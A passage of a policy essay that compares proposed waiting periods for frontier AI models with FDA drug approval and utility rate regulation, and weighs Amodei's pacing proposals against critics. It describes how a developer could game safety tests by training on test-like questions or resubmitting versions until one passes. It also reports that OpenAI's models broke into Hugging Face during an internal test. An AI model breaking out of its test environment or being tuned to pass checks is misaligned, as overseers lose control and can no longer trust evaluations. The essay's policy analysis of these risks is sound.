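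A fixed wait doesn't require anyone to learn anything before it ends. Amodei's proposed law would also require testing and evaluators, which could fill the time, but Anthropic has not said what its researchers must find out within 14 days. A short trial could still be useful practice. It might show whether the company can keep a new model away from its research teams and how much the restriction slows their work. Anthropic would need to publish both results for other companies to benefit.

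Drug approvals bunched before the FDA's deadlines. Test results could similarly bunch near the end of a fixed AI waiting period, even if officials have no approval decision to make. If officials reported a fault on day 28 and the repair took three weeks, the developer would have to postpone its launch or release the model with the fault. An interim report after two weeks would help.

Amodei's version does let an agency decide to extend the wait, but if the agency did nothing, the company could start using the model. Officials short of time would therefore tend to let a dangerous model through. This is worse than the FDA's position, because a drug stays off the market if the FDA misses its date. Congress could give the agency a short automatic extension whenever a specific test was unfinished. It should also avoid cutting the agency's budget for being late, because that would encourage officials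 to rush the last few days.

### Holds that end when a model is safe enough

Utility regulation works best when a company that makes an improvement keeps some of the gain. A fixed waiting period gives an AI developer no such reward for finishing safety work early. Suppose a developer would earn 10 a week from a new model and could spend 25 on extra safety staff to finish the necessary work five weeks sooner. If the wait ends when the model passes a test, the developer gains 50 − 25 = 25 by hiring them. If the wait is fixed, the developer loses the 25 because it can't release the model any sooner.

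A hold that ends when a model passes a safety test therefore encourages useful work, but only as a way to pass the test. An AI developer could raise its score without making its model much safer, for example by training the model on questions like those in the test. Similarly, a utility can cut its costs by neglecting maintenance.

A developer could also keep submitting versions of a model until one passes. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 80 percent of the time. If the developer submitted five slightly different versions, and the results were independent, at least one would have a 67 percent chance of passing. Evaluators working inside the company could reduce this problem by recording every version and every failed test. Classified tests also help, because developers can't train on questions they have never seen.

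A regulator might also weaken the incentive by changing the standard too often. If the pass mark rose every time a developer beat it, better safety work would mostly make the next test harder, much as a utility gains little from cutting its costs when the commission resets prices every month. But a fixed standard would become too weak as models grew more capable. The regulator could announce increases a year or so in advance, so that a developer that prepared early would still benefit.

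Lifland thinks that pacing by safety results is the wrong approach for now. He expects that, with the current science, arguments about whether a model is safe enough will be unavoidable. He still wants the government to be able to block models, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the public's interests against their own. But he puts more hope in limits on how much computing power companies use for AI research.

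Such limits would be easier to measure, but they wouldn't directly reward safety either. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls them "input limits" and thinks companies could game them fairly easily, for instance by recording an experiment as part of running their products. Companies would also have a reason to look for ways to make more progress with less computing, a distortion a little like the one Averch and Johnson described for utilities.

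Liability could supply some of the missing incentive. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as arguing that a company should have to pay for harm it causes through carelessness even if it followed an AI safety law. A developer that passed the test would then still gain from making its model safer. Both think liability isn't enough by itself. One reason is that a company worth 200 can't pay for a disaster that costs 1,000, so it would ignore most of the possible damage.

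### Where the comparisons break down

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines, and Carson Ezell consider whether the agency's "approval regulation" is a good model for AI. Under approval regulation, a product needs a licence that depends at least partly on required experiments. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that simply copying this approach would suit frontier AI poorly, though better tests and experience with other kinds of AI rules could solve some of the problems.

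One difficulty they raise is defining the product. A pill contains the same molecule on the day of approval and five years later, but an AI developer can retrain a model, change its safeguards or connect it to new tools within weeks. Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 in less than three weeks. Requiring fresh approval for every change would delay urgent repairs, but if no change needed approval, the model on sale might soon differ greatly from the one approved. A regulator could let companies strengthen safeguards immediately and require a new review only when a change gave the model more ability or more access.

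Carpenter and Ezell also point out that several companies may share responsibility for how an AI system behaves. One might train the model, another build it into a product, and a customer give it access to a bank account. Testing the model alone could miss a danger that appears only when it is combined with the product or the customer's account. A drug regulator, by contrast, can usually hold one manufacturer responsible for a medicine.

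They also stress deep uncertainty about AI's harms. A drug trial measures a known outcome, such as survival, in a particular group of patients. For a new kind of AI failure, nobody may know what to measure or how likely the failure is. In that case, the break-even rule is more useful for finding out what people disagree about than for choosing how many days to delay.

Harm from an AI model can also spread beyond the people who choose to use it. A patient who takes a dangerous drug mostly risks their own health, but an AI model can help one person attack thousands of others, and anyone can copy an open-weight model. Rivals are much closer behind than in medicine, where a patent can keep copies of a drug off the market for years. When the FDA delays a drug, it usually knows that patients won't soon get an identical one elsewhere, whereas an AI regulator may have only a few months before a similar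 model appears.

The biggest problem with the June order is that it starts too late. A drug in a company's warehouse harms nobody, but an AI model can do harm before it is released. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any release to partners. A rule that starts 30 days before that release would not have covered the test. Amodei's proposed risk assessments and evaluators would have, at least in principle, because they begin during training.

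An AI regulator has an easier job in other respects. A developer that runs a closed model on its own computers can record how people use it and switch it off for everyone within hours, as Anthropic did. Finding and returning every packet of a drug would take much longer. Early release of a closed model with good monitoring is therefore less risky than the drug comparison suggests, at least when the possible damage builds up slowly.

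The utility comparison has limits too. A commission can check a utility's spending in its accounts because spending is measured in money, but safety has no similar unit. A utility's customers also can't easily leave, so a commission can let it keep its savings for five years. An AI developer that waits even five months may lose its customers to a rival.

### The argument over pacing

Some of Amodei's strongest critics think his proposals are far too weak. Lifland believes making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would have the United States continue as slowly as it could without losing to China.

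Häggström (2026) criticises the 14-day wait more bluntly in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, with Amodei offering to slow to 50. After reading about the wait, he changed the 50 to 85. Häggström assumes that six generations of Claude remain before a critical point. In that case, the waits would add only 84 days in total, even if research stopped completely during each one.

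Amodei replies that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would deprive people of great benefits. He also thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. In the driving comparison, he argues that going more slowly lets the driver see further, because researchers learn from each new model. If they don't learn enough to find the edge, Häggström's advice to stop is correct.

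The modelling is harder for Amodei to answer, because the 60-day wait falls short of his own target. He hopes for an extra year or two, and the wait would provide about a third of one year. His proposed law includes other measures that could add time, and his September plan included coordination with China. But the waiting period can't provide the time he wants unless the agency makes it much longer.

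Others object that even a few months' delay could erase the United States' lead. The leading open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail by about four to seven months in cyber abilities. If Chinese developers kept working at full speed, a four-month delay might close most of that gap. The gap would shrink less if those developers depend on copying American models, since slower American progress would slow them too. Amodei would also tighten export controls on advanced chips to keep the lead large enough to allow some caution. Leicht expects American politicians to act without waiting for an agreement with China, because they consider the lead big enough already.

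Leicht complains that nobody has defined pacing well enough to put it into law. He distinguishes limits on inputs, safety standards that a developer must meet before continuing, and limits on how much progress is allowed at a time, and would use all of them in sequence. He fears that without a workable plan, politicians will respond crudely to a crisis, such as by closing a laboratory or banning new models. They may not have long to prepare, and Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likens the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's talking tree Treebeard.

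This worry leads Leicht to an argument that might appeal to people who want faster AI. If developers slow down enough for defenders and institutions to keep up, they may avoid a disaster that leads the government to take control of the industry. The slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI," from Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), expresses a similar idea.

The history of drug regulation gives this some support. The sulfanilamide and thalidomide disasters led to stricter laws, and the efficacy requirement is still in force. A company that prevents a disaster may also prevent decades of stricter rules. But the same history suggests that a temporary rule slowing AI releases could easily outlast the danger. Congress could make any waiting period expire after two or three years unless it voted to renew it.

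People who fear losing AI's benefits have a serious point. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, shares some of their urgency. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom counts, a 126-day delay would lead to about 2.1 million deaths that AI could have prevented. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives in expectation than it lost if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.03 percentage points. A delay might not achieve even that small reduction if nobody did any safety work during it.

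Finally, rules can protect companies already ahead. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, observes that large companies have read the White House framework, while officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small company can't prepare for a test it knows nothing about. Long waits also hurt new companies most, as in Carpenter's model of drug approval. It would help to publish a threshold high enough to exempt most small developers, and to fund the tests publicly.

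Secret rules also make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model and clear a competitor's for political reasons. Critics of the FDA's priority vouchers raised similar suspicions, but they could see which companies had received one. The Center wants Congress to let the government restrict dangerous models temporarily, but only if it discloses each restriction and the developer can challenge it in court.
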